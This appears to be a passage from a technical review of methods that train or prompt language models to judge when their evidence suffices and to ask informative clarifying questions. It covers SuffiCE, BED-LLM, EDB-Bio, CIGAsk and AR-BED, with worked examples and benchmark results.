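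The SuffiCE experiments covered four models and used emergency admissions, medical exam cases and questions that require combining three Wikipedia paragraphs. Compared with each model's confidence before training, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate over ten answers.

Much of the largest improvement came from correcting general overconfidence. On the Wikipedia questions, SuffiCE lowered Qwen3.5-9B's Brier score from 0.197 to 0.078, but simply rescaling the model's original confidence lowered it to 0.099. But rescaling can't teach a model which evidence matters. SuffiCE raised the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success from 0.36 to 0.67. The correlation was 0.39 with rescaling and 0.53 when a model trained for equally long on complete evidence only.

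One of the Wikipedia questions asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion. The relevant paragraphs lead from Islam to Ali to Abu Musa Ashaari. On questions of this type, the untrained model was 71% confident when it saw only the first two relevant paragraphs, but it answered correctly 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence to 16%. The researchers added irrelevant paragraphs to keep the total at three, so the model couldn't succeed by counting paragraphs.

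They also held the number of relevant paragraphs at two and varied which two the model saw. The untrained confidence was similar for every pair. The trained confidence, like the success rate, was low for the pair without the final paragraph and higher for the pairs that included it.

A case of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder in newborns, shows the same pattern in medicine:

| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
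|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The trained model was still overconfident when it had only the history, but a threshold of 80% would have made it wait for the biopsy. It would not have named the biopsy as the missing evidence, because SuffiCE only teaches a model whether to seek more information. SuffiCE also doesn't change how the answering model uses evidence. It measures sufficiency only by whether the answer is correct, so a correct answer recalled from training counts as much as one the evidence supports.

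The training transferred only partly between the medical datasets. After training on exam cases, Qwen3.5-9B ranked emergency cases better, with AUROC rising from 0.689 to 0.746, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. Predicting a model's success also doesn't seem to require privileged access to that model, since a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict Kimi K2.6's success about as well as Kimi did.

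### Using disagreement between answers

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tests a method that requires no training. GPT-4o mini answered questions ten times at each of five levels of context, from the full passage down to nothing. On 148 questions that clearly depended on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% as the text was removed, but the most common answer still accounted for 52% of the samples. Entropy, which also reflects how the other answers are spread, tracked the loss of accuracy more closely.

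Entropy had a modest advantage. With half the passage available, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, compared with 19% for the share of the most common answer. The 148 questions also favored entropy, because van Buuren had selected them partly for their high entropy without the passage.

Both measures fail when a model repeats a mistake. Without a passage about the Super Bowl, GPT-4o mini consistently expanded "AFC" as "Asian Football Confederation" instead of "American Football Conference". About 10% of the questions had a consistent wrong answer like this. SuffiCE could learn to detect such cases because its training labels depend on whether answers are correct, not on whether they agree, but training it requires problems with known answers.

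### Supplying the evidence the model named

To directly test a model's statement about what would change its answer, a tester can supply that evidence and check whether the answer moves as stated. In the shipment example, the model estimates a 40% chance that the shipment will be late, which would rise to 85% if the ship missed its sailing and fall to 25% if it left on time. A tester could add a port record of a missed sailing to the original prompt, sample 30 new estimates and average them. The tester would then do the same with a record of an on-time departure and with an equally long record that didn't mention the sailing.

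Suppose the model's estimate starts at 40% and averages 62% after a missed sailing, 35% after an on-time departure and 41% after an irrelevant record. The model named a fact that moves its estimate in the right direction, but it overstated the effect. A missed sailing adds 22 points instead of the predicted 45, and an on-time departure removes 5 instead of the predicted 15. The irrelevant record adds only 1 point, so the movement comes from the news about the ship and not from the extra text.

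The new estimates should come from fresh conversations that don't include the model's earlier answer or its statement about the evidence. Otherwise the model could stick to its answer or move by the stated amount to be consistent. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the original answer and instructions in view strongly affected how models answered an edited question. Testing the ordinary conversation as well would show what the buyer is likely to see. The tester should also word the port record in several ways, because the format of the coin tosses mattered so much.

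Unlike a score based on market prices, this check can cover both possible outcomes before anyone knows whether the ship sailed. But it only tests whether the model predicted its own response. A model that jumped to 99% as it predicted would pass, even if only 85% of such shipments were late. Inconsistent probabilities can give an early warning of such errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models' conditional probabilities averaged to their overall probabilities, as they should, and found that persistent inconsistency was a sign of error.

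No study seems to have run this complete check on facts about the world. Mayne and colleagues came closest with their 2025 test of minimal edits, but those edits changed the case the model was judging. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model names the evidence it considers redundant, and the test checks whether the remaining evidence still leads to the right answer. It doesn't check whether the model can name a missing fact that would change its answer.

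Pal and colleagues supplied new facts and compared the model's response with what its earlier answers implied, but they chose the facts themselves. Bronder also chose the facts, and included a reply with no information as a control. Bui's models recorded their claims before seeing criticism, but did not record what evidence would overturn them. A complete check would combine these designs. The model would choose the fact and state both conditional probabilities, and the experimenter would then supply each possible answer, along with an uninformative control.

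## Choosing what to ask by calculating expected information gain

If a model can state how each possible answer to a question would change its estimate, a program can use those numbers to choose what to ask, instead of asking the model which fact matters most. The program calculates the expected information gain of each candidate question from the model's probabilities and picks the one with the highest gain. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this usually led to better questions than the models chose directly, but it is slower and can fail badly when the model overlooks the true answer.

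### Four shipments and a choice of questions

Suppose the buyer asks whether "the shipment" will be late, but four are on the way: mugs and lamps by ship, and rugs and clocks by air. The model has no reason to favor any of them. It lists the four possibilities, which researchers call hypotheses, and proposes some questions. For each question, it then estimates the chance that the buyer would say yes under each hypothesis:

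| Question | Mugs | Lamps | Rugs | Clocks | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it coming by ship? | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Is it the rugs? | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Is it fragile? | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Did you order it this year? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Have you told your customers about it? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last column comes from the formula

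gain = H(average chance of yes) − average of H(chance of yes under each hypothesis).

For the question about the ship, the average chance of yes is 50%, so the reply has one bit of entropy. Each hypothesis fixes the reply, so there is nothing to subtract and the gain is one bit. The reply about the customers is just as hard to predict, but it would be equally hard to predict even given which shipment the buyer meant, so the gain is zero.

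Measuring the uncertainty about the shipment gives the same results. Four equally likely hypotheses have 2 bits of entropy. A question that splits them evenly leaves two hypotheses, which have 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. Asking about the rugs leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and three hypotheses, which have 1.58 bits, the rest of the time, so the expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 = 0.81 bits.

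The model therefore asks whether the shipment is coming by ship. If the buyer says yes, the program discards the rugs and clocks and starts again with the other two. Asking about the mugs then identifies the shipment. Splitting the shipments evenly always takes two questions here, while naming one shipment at a time takes 2.25 on average. With 16 shipments, the figures would be 4 and about 8.4.

### How models question on their own

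Without this kind of help, language models from 2024 and early 2025 were poor at asking questions over many turns. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced AR-Bench, which gives a model 25 rounds to solve one of three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the model questions five suspects in a murder. In the second, it asks yes/no questions to explain an odd story, such as how someone could receive a letter from a friend dated a week after the friend's funeral. In the third, it guesses a four-digit number with no repeated digits, and after each guess it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced.

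GPT-4o found the number in only 35% of games, and it misunderstood the replies in 61% of the games it lost. Undergraduates did much better on the benchmark. A program could find the number well within 25 guesses by listing all 5,040 possible numbers and, after each reply, deleting those that the reply ruled out.

The models made most of their progress early. Their average score for uncovering the key facts rose by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. Llama 3.1 70B's success rate at guessing numbers rose from 8% with 25 rounds to just 18% with 100. In the murder cases, models wasted turns on questions like "Did you notice anything unusual?" A more useful question was whether the suspect had touched the candlestick the killer used.

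Zhou and colleagues also tried Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that chooses questions by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty. With a small Llama model, it did worse than plain prompting. They attribute this to the method's need for a well-defined set of possible answers, which is hard to write down for a strange story.

### Guessing animals and clarifying code

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have the model write a new list of possible answers before every question instead of using a fixed list. They tested the method on a version of 20 Questions with ten questions and 15 target animals. The model had to find each target among all the animals it could think of, and GPT-4o-mini answered its questions. On each turn, the model listed 20 animals, checked them against the replies so far, and proposed five questions. The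 program then chose the question that split the 20 animals most evenly.

After each game, the model ranked ten guesses. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it wasn't on the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 6.2 with questions chosen by expected information gain, 5.1 when it picked from five questions of its own, and 4.9 when it simply asked a question. GPT-4o-mini averaged 6.8, 6.6 and 5.5, so the calculation was barely better than letting this stronger model pick.

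The method treats the listed animals as equally likely. When Kobalczyk and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's own probabilities for the animals instead, the score fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This is probably because a model's probability for an animal reflects how readily it writes that name, which poorly predicts the animal another player has in mind.

In a second test, the model clarified requests for computer code. One request was for a function that removes all elements occurring more than once from a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could return [4, 3, 5] or only [3]. The model wrote several candidate functions and proposed inputs to ask the user about. The program then ran every function on every input, so it no longer had to rely on imagined replies. Asking about [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] would show which version the user wants, but asking about [1, 2, 3] would not, because both versions return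 it unchanged.

After four such questions, 87.2% of GPT-4o-mini's programs for a set of competition problems were correct, compared with 75.1% when the model chose its own inputs. On an easier set, the calculation made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini (83.8% against 83.5%), but it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 75.9% to 85.0%. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that more capable models gain less. This held for the two models on the easier set, but on the competition problems GPT-4o-mini gained more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

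Asking the user for a function's output can reveal more than asking a yes/no question, because the question has more possible answers. In the extreme case, a model could show the user every candidate program and ask which one is right. That single question would identify the right program, but the user would have to do most of the work.

### Allowing for doubtful replies

Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that each hypothesis determines a single truthful reply, so all that matters is how evenly a question splits the hypotheses. This assumption works for inputs to a function but not for matters of taste. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. Like the question about the buyer's customers, this question has an unpredictable reply but no value. BED-LLM therefore uses the full formula from the shipment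 example, which subtracts the uncertainty about the reply that would remain even if the correct hypothesis were known.

Choudhury and colleagues tested it on the full 20 Questions game with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. On each turn, the model listed hypotheses, with a target of at least 15, and proposed 15 questions. The table averages the success rates of six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, over the three categories. The times are how long Qwen2.5-72B took to play all 100 animal games.

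| How the question is chosen | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 71% | 2 h 29 min |
| Calculation that ignores doubt about replies | 58% | 2 h 46 min |
| Most even split, with one definite reply per hypothesis | 55% | 2 h 31 min |
| Calculation from the model's probabilities for hypotheses | 42% | 41 h 14 min |
| Model reasons, then asks | 40% | 35 min |
| Model picks from a list of candidate questions | 39% | 45 min |
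| Model asks directly | 30% | 26 min |
| Full calculation, keeping contradicted hypotheses | 27% | 3 h 11 min |

The comparison between 71% and 39% is the most informative because the model produced hypotheses and candidate questions in the same way in both cases, and only the final choice of question differed. The models could write good questions but often failed to recognize the best one.

The calculation also depends on discarding hypotheses that the replies have ruled out. After learning that a celebrity was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates. Choudhury and colleagues therefore have the model check each name against every earlier reply and drop the name if any of those replies would have had less than a 20% chance of being given for that person. Without this check, the full calculation did worse than choosing questions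 without any calculation.

The row with 42% shows the result when the program instead asks the model for new probabilities over all the celebrities after each possible reply, and measures how far the uncertainty falls. Both methods would give the same gain if the model's probabilities were consistent. But when the researchers drew 200 names from a model, most came from a small group that included Vincent van Gogh. Models seem much better at judging whether Van Gogh was European than at judging how likely it is that someone is thinking of him.

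In a separate test, the model asked five multiple-choice questions about a simulated person's taste in films and then recommended ten films. As in 20 Questions, a language model gave the answers, and here it also rated the recommendations. BED-LLM's recommendations got better ratings than those of the other methods, but the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. The benefit remained when different models asked and answered the questions, but Choudhury and colleagues didn't test the method on people.

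### Judging biological hypotheses

A model can answer most yes/no questions about animals and celebrities from memory. Experimental results are harder to weigh because they vary in reliability and in how closely they relate to the question. In October 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues introduced the benchmark EDB-Bio in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. It contains about 96,000 hypotheses about how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants influence traits such as disease.

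One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related results. In this example, one shows the drug lowering the gene's activity in lung cancer cells, and another shows it raising the activity by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. The model then gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis counts as true if an experiment the model hasn't seen supports it, and in this case the experiment did support it.

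Half the hypotheses in the benchmark are true, so a forecaster who always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. The table compares two leading models from mid-2026 with Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, and with three versions of Qwen3-30B, called Ibis0, that Igoe and colleagues trained on this task. The last column gives the Brier score after they rescaled each model's probabilities to fit known outcomes.

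| | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

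Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were mostly too low, and they scored slightly worse than a constant 50% would have. Low probabilities might be sensible outside the benchmark, which makes half the hypotheses true, because only about 9% of all measurements in the drug data show a significant effect. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

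Rescaling the probabilities removed most of the problem, which shows that their scale was the leading models' main weakness. But rescaling requires known outcomes from the same kind of experiment, and a scientist working with a new kind may not have any.

Training worked better. Igoe and colleagues rewarded two versions of Ibis0 according to the Brier score of the probabilities they stated. They trained a third version, a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text, with another proper scoring rule. All three versions beat the constant forecast in every field, and reasoning before answering didn't help after training. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept much of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones.

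### Updates that are too large

Revealing the results one at a time shows how much each one changes a model's confidence in a hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues compared these changes, measured in log-odds, with how much more often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large.

Every model had a slope below 1. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3 without reasoning, 0.41 for the Ibis0 classifier and 0.89 for Ibis0 without reasoning. Only the last had a margin of error that included 1. If a result moved Qwen3 from 50% to 90%, a slope of 0.13 implies that it should have moved to only about 57%. For the same change, the classifier should have moved to about 71%.

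Some of this overreaction may not be real, because a model that writes out its probability can give a different number each time it runs, and those random changes lower the slope. The classifier always gives the same number for the same evidence, so random variation can't explain its slope of 0.41. Although it had the best forecasts overall, its individual updates were more than twice as large as they should have been.

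The direction of the updates was better. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. But the models didn't always give the most weight to the results that biologists had ranked as most relevant. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 overweighted genome-wide summaries of a drug's effects relative to measurements of the gene in question.

### Choosing the next experiment

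Igoe and colleagues then hid the results of 16 candidate experiments and had each method choose which one to reveal first. They used 512 hypotheses from each field.

Calculating the gain requires a guess at what each experiment would find. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3 to write one plausible favorable result and one unfavorable result for each experiment. The classifier estimated how likely the favorable result was and how probable the main hypothesis would be after each result. The program then computed the expected drop in entropy, as for the missed sailing. This takes five model calls per experiment, or 80 for all 16.

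Experiments chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average. Using real results from the training data instead of simulated ones gave 0.131 bits. When the researchers asked a model which result would most change its belief, no model's choices averaged more than 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 bits for random choices.

When asked directly, Ibis0 without reasoning was no better than the other models at naming a useful experiment, although its probabilities were far better calibrated than those of Claude Opus 5. Having well-calibrated beliefs about a hypothesis therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can name good evidence. To choose well, Ibis0 would have to imagine the possible results of 16 experiments, predict how each result would change its belief, and compare the averages for the experiments. Its training rewarded only the probability it gave for results it had already been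 shown. The program gets such probabilities from the classifier and carries out the other steps itself.

Part of the calculation's advantage comes from the researchers measuring every method's gain with the classifier's beliefs, which the calculation also uses. An experiment that would have changed Claude Opus 5's mind therefore scored low if it didn't change the classifier's beliefs. The classifier's tendency to overreact may also have inflated the gains. And because the classifier can't answer questions in words, the trained model that the researchers asked directly was a different version of Ibis0.

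The advantage of calculation was smaller when measured by the number of experiments needed to reach a given level of belief in the correct conclusion. Choosing experiments by calculation took 30% to 40% fewer than choosing at random, but it only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5's own choices. On the drug data, the best calculated and prompted choices were statistically tied even when measured in bits of information.

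BED-LLM gives clearer evidence that choosing a good question is a separate skill from writing one, because its games have a right answer and the models chose from questions they had written themselves. The same difference between writing options and choosing among them may explain why the models Mayne and colleagues tested so often missed the smallest edit that would change their answer.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

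A missing hypothesis can make the program certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the buyer means a fifth shipment, of spoons, which is also coming by ship. The buyer says that the shipment is coming by ship and that it isn't the mugs. Only the lamps remain on the list, so the calculated uncertainty is zero. Writing a new list after each reply helps only if a later list includes the spoons. But a short list can be enough for choosing a question. In one celebrity game, ten names ranked five questions in the same order as 85 names did.

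The predicted replies can also be wrong. If the buyer gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, the gain from asking about the ship falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Asking about the rugs would then be better, provided the buyer always answered that question correctly. A program that trusts every reply would also discard the right shipment one time in ten. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes or say "I don't know", but leave this out of their calculation. Simulated experiments have a similar weakness. When Igoe and colleagues checked their simulator, the supposedly favorable result was more favorable than the supposedly unfavorable one in only 83% of cases.

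With 20 animals and five questions, Kobalczyk and colleagues' method can take about 125 model calls to choose one question, while direct prompting takes one. They argue that the value of a good question outweighs the extra computation. This is easier to accept for a laboratory choosing an experiment that will take weeks than for a chatbot whose user is waiting for a reply.

All three methods choose the best single question at each step, so they can miss facts that are useful only together. Choudhury and colleagues accept this limitation because planning through to the end of the conversation usually takes too much computation.

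Kobalczyk and colleagues' formula subtracts the cost of a question from its gain, but their experiments set all the costs equal. Igoe and colleagues also give every experiment the same cost. In practice, the buyer can say in a few seconds which shipment is late, while sending someone to inspect a container costs money. Subtracting that money from a gain in bits requires a price per bit, and the right price depends on what the buyer will do with the answer.

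Without a cost, the program also has no basis for stopping while any uncertainty remains. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how to determine when a model has asked enough. If the program were given the cost of a backup order, it could stop as soon as no reply would change the buyer's decision.

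## Training models to ask for the decisive fact

Calculating the value of every candidate question before each turn is slow, so researchers have also trained models to ask good questions directly. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026), a game of Twenty Questions took 39 seconds with a model trained this way and 2,376 seconds with BED-LLM, which repeats the calculation at every turn.

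Early methods gave the model good examples to copy. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) had a model hold clarifying dialogues, kept those that led to good answers and trained the model on them. This treats useless questions in a successful dialogue the same as useful ones. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of questions to train a model to prefer the one with the higher expected information gain. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training couldn't adapt as the model's questions changed, because the pairs were collected in advance. Most of the 2026 methods use reinforcement learning, which scores the questions the model is currently asking. They differ mainly in what they reward.

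### Rewarding a reply that makes the right answer more likely

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* introduced CIGAsk in September 2026. The method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps. Its main test is PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial tables. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In one ambiguous question, the user asks for the operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the right answer is 73,260.

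With prompting alone, a model asked the user for more context. The user repeated the question, and the model answered 131,028. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

The final answer earns up to 1 point, depending on how closely its words match the correct answer. Each clarifying question earns 0.3 times the log-ratio of the correct answer's probability with and without the user's reply. The model also gets 0.3 points for asking when the dataset marks the user's question as ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for not asking. When the user's question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly.

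Suppose a reference model gives 73,260 a probability of 20% without the reply and 80% once it knows that the user means 2019. The question about the period then earns 0.3 × ln(80/20) = 0.42 points. If the user only repeats the original question, the probability stays at 20% and the question earns nothing. These are the possible totals:

| What the model does | Answer | Reply | When to ask | Total |
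|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Guesses correctly without asking | 1 | – | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Guesses wrongly without asking | 0 | – | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Training compares five responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The reply reward applies only to the question that prompted the reply, so a useless question isn't rewarded for the reply to a later, better one.

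The researchers limit the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2. A helpful reply can therefore add up to 0.6 points, while a misleading one subtracts at most 0.15. This stops a few extreme replies from dominating the training, but the average score no longer equals the information gained, and questions that sometimes draw misleading replies score higher than they should.

The reference model has to stay frozen because the scores would otherwise change during training. Suppose the model in training learned to assume that users mean the latest year. The reply "2019" would then add little to its confidence, and a good question would earn less than before. When the researchers scored with the current model instead, performance dropped sharply, as the last row of the next table shows.

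### Learning when to ask

The table gives results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o played the user.

| | Answer score | Score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to always ask first | 0.177 | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 0.418 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
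| Trained on example dialogues only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the reply reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| CIGAsk scored by the current model | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

When the prompt let the untrained model choose whether to ask for clarification, it asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones. CIGAsk reversed this, but the trained model still asked about 26% of clear questions. Because most PACIFIC questions are clear, about three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. Out of 100 typical questions, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

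The reward may encourage this. On its own, the reward for when to ask favors asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three, because the model gets no reward for not asking when a question is clear. A bonus of 0.3 for not asking in those cases would raise the threshold to one in two. The training procedure rescales rewards within each group of responses, so these thresholds are approximate. The base model also matters. With the same rewards, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, so most of its requests would be justified. Its answer score was 0.774.

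Without the reward for when to ask, the 7B model rarely asked, and about twice as many of its questions failed. It would ask a question and then answer it itself, or restate the user's question without asking anything.

The evidence for the reply reward is weaker at this model size. Removing it lowered the score after asking from 0.768 to 0.700, but each row comes from a single training run. In the reward for when to ask, changing 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the overall score to about 0.70, which is worse than removing that reward altogether. This erratic pattern suggests that differences of several points could be due to chance. The reply reward made a much larger difference in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, where the score after asking fell almost to zero without it.

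### Taking the beliefs from the model in training

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, from June 2026, uses a similar reward but takes the probabilities from the model being trained. Its setting is τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle retail orders and airline bookings for customers who leave out details. A second, smaller model, called the clarifier, can ask the customer a question after the agent uses a tool.

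The clarifier's reward is the increase in the average log probability per token that it gives to a written description of what the customer wants. The reward is zero if the clarifier asks nothing and negative if its question only adds distracting text.

The clarifier's confidence before each question showed no steady drift during training, and its average reward rose steadily, so this setup seems to have avoided the problem that CIGAsk had when the current model did the scoring. A likely reason is that the clarifier learns only to write questions. CIGAsk's model also learns to answer them, which directly changes the probabilities used to score its questions.

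The two methods also calculate the "before" probability differently. CIGAsk removes only the user's reply, while the clarifier's reward removes both the question and the reply. A clarifier that asks "Do you want to exchange the blue shirt for a red one?" could therefore earn credit for details in its own question, even if the customer says almost nothing.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, training the clarifier reduced its questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The agent's success rate was 15.4% with no clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 17.8% with the trained one. Giving the agent the customer's full request at the start raised success only to 18.0%, so missing information probably caused few of its failures. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added an average of 0.3 steps per task.

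Success fell from 17.8% to 12.8% when the researchers rewarded the probability after the reply without subtracting the probability before it. This drop is hard to explain. Training compares questions written at the same point in the same conversation, which all have the same "before" probability, so subtracting it should not change which questions the training favors. The gap may be due to chance or to some other difference between the runs, such as how each one scored silence.

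Hartmann and colleagues' method, ASIG, scores a question without needing a reply. It applies BED-LLM's calculation during training instead of during use. In games of Twenty Questions, it rewards the model for each question's expected information gain, calculated from the model's own list of possible targets. The model also gets 5 points for guessing the target and loses 1 for any question that isn't a correct guess, so that it learns to finish the game as well as gather information. Because the model rarely made a specific guess at first, the researchers trained it on these points alone before adding the information reward.

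ASIG more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on animals and plants, two categories that weren't in its training. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. After training, the smaller model made specific guesses earlier, so some of its improvement may come from guessing sooner rather than asking better questions. The researchers didn't test the two rewards separately.

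If the true target isn't on the model's list, a question can still earn a high information reward for neatly dividing the wrong possibilities.

### Averaging over all the possible replies

In AR-BED, which Kriz and colleagues introduced in October 2026, an independent model supplies the beliefs. The researchers fixed a list of 200 animals in advance. For each question the trained model asks, GPT-5 estimates how likely the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for every animal on the list. A program uses these estimates to track which animals still fit the conversation and to calculate the question's expected information gain. The trained model, Gemma 4 E4B, is small and open. It reasons in writing before each question, and the reward applies to both the reasoning and the question.

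Averaging over the possible replies removes luck from the reward. When the buyer's four shipments are equally likely, asking "Is it the rugs?" yields 2 bits if the reply is yes and 0.42 bits if it is no, for an average of 0.81 bits. Asking "Is it coming by ship?" always yields 1 bit. A reward based on the actual reply would score the rugs question twice as high as the ship question when the reply is yes, while a reward based on the average always favors the ship question.

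The model identified 43.3% of animals when trained with the averaged reward, compared with 34.0% when the reward used the actual replies. The averaged reward also led to better results on plants and countries, although the model had trained only on animals. It led to worse results on celebrities, at 17.3% compared with 23.3%.

The fixed list determines what the model learns. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list of 100 mammals, "Is it a mammal?" received almost no reward, because every animal on the list was a mammal. That model identified 16.7% of animals, compared with 41.3% for a model trained on 100 varied animals. The mammal-trained model did worse even on mammals, perhaps because the other model learned about more kinds of features from the varied list.

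Written reasoning helped only when the researchers trained it. Letting the untrained model reason lowered its success in all four categories. A model trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants.

Kriz and colleagues also compared AR-BED with ASIG, using only ASIG's information reward. Without reasoning, ASIG did no better than the untrained model. With reasoning, it improved substantially but remained behind AR-BED on three of the four categories. This favors independent beliefs, but the comparison left out ASIG's points for a correct guess, so it didn't test ASIG as Hartmann and colleagues designed it.

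A reward that looks one question ahead gives no credit to a fact useful only in combination with another. Kriz and colleagues tested this on a small problem with 32 diseases and 25 medical tests. Only eight of the tests are informative about the disease in a given case, and which eight depends on the patient's context. A further test reveals only the context, so its immediate information gain about the disease is zero.

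A model trained on a two-step reward learned to start with the context test, while a model trained on a one-step reward avoided it. After five tests, the two-step model had enough information to identify 75.0% of the diseases, compared with 30.2% for the one-step model. These results come from a single training run on a problem designed to require planning. In ordinary games of Twenty Questions, looking further ahead gave only tiny gains.

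### Copying a program that asks well

If the rules of a game are fully known, a program can play it almost perfectly and a model can learn from the program's play. In November 2026, Li, Chang and Garcia tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on three games in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. In the first, the player works out three hidden logic circuits from 18 tests, each revealing one bit. In the second, the player asks a user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends a new film. In the third, the player guesses a five-letter word from a list of 40, with feedback on each letter. The program updates its probabilities after every answer and asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

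Llama solved none of the circuit puzzles before training and 92.7% afterwards. The average number of word guesses fell from 32.0 to 3.4.

Training a model to copy the program's questions did not always lead to good recommendations. On films, a model trained this way recommended the user's favorite only 8.5% of the time. An ideal calculation from the same replies would have found the favorite 30.5% of the time, so the model had asked useful questions but couldn't make good use of the replies. Its success rate stayed at 8.5% even when it was given the program's questions and answers.

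Li and colleagues then had the model also write down the program's beliefs, such as how much the user seems to value each feature of a film. This raised success on the film task to 34.5%, compared with 41.0% for the program itself. On the circuit task, writing down beliefs made almost no difference, because the test results are part of the solution. Training that rewards only the choice of question could therefore fail to teach a model to use the answers.

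The program was also a better teacher than a larger language model. When the teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, the trained model solved none of the circuit puzzles.

The methods differ in whose beliefs they use and in what someone has to supply before training can start:

| Method | What training favors | Source of beliefs | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*) | Replies that make the correct answer more likely, and asking only when needed | Frozen reference model | Correct answers and ambiguity labels |
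| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* | Replies that make the user's goal more likely | Model in training | A description of each user's goal |
| ASIG (Hartmann and colleagues) | Expected information gain and correct guesses | Model in training | A hidden target for each game |
| AR-BED (Kriz and colleagues) | Expected information gain | GPT-5 and a fixed list | A list that covers the possibilities |
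| Copying a program (Li and colleagues) | The program's questions and beliefs | The program | The full rules of the task |

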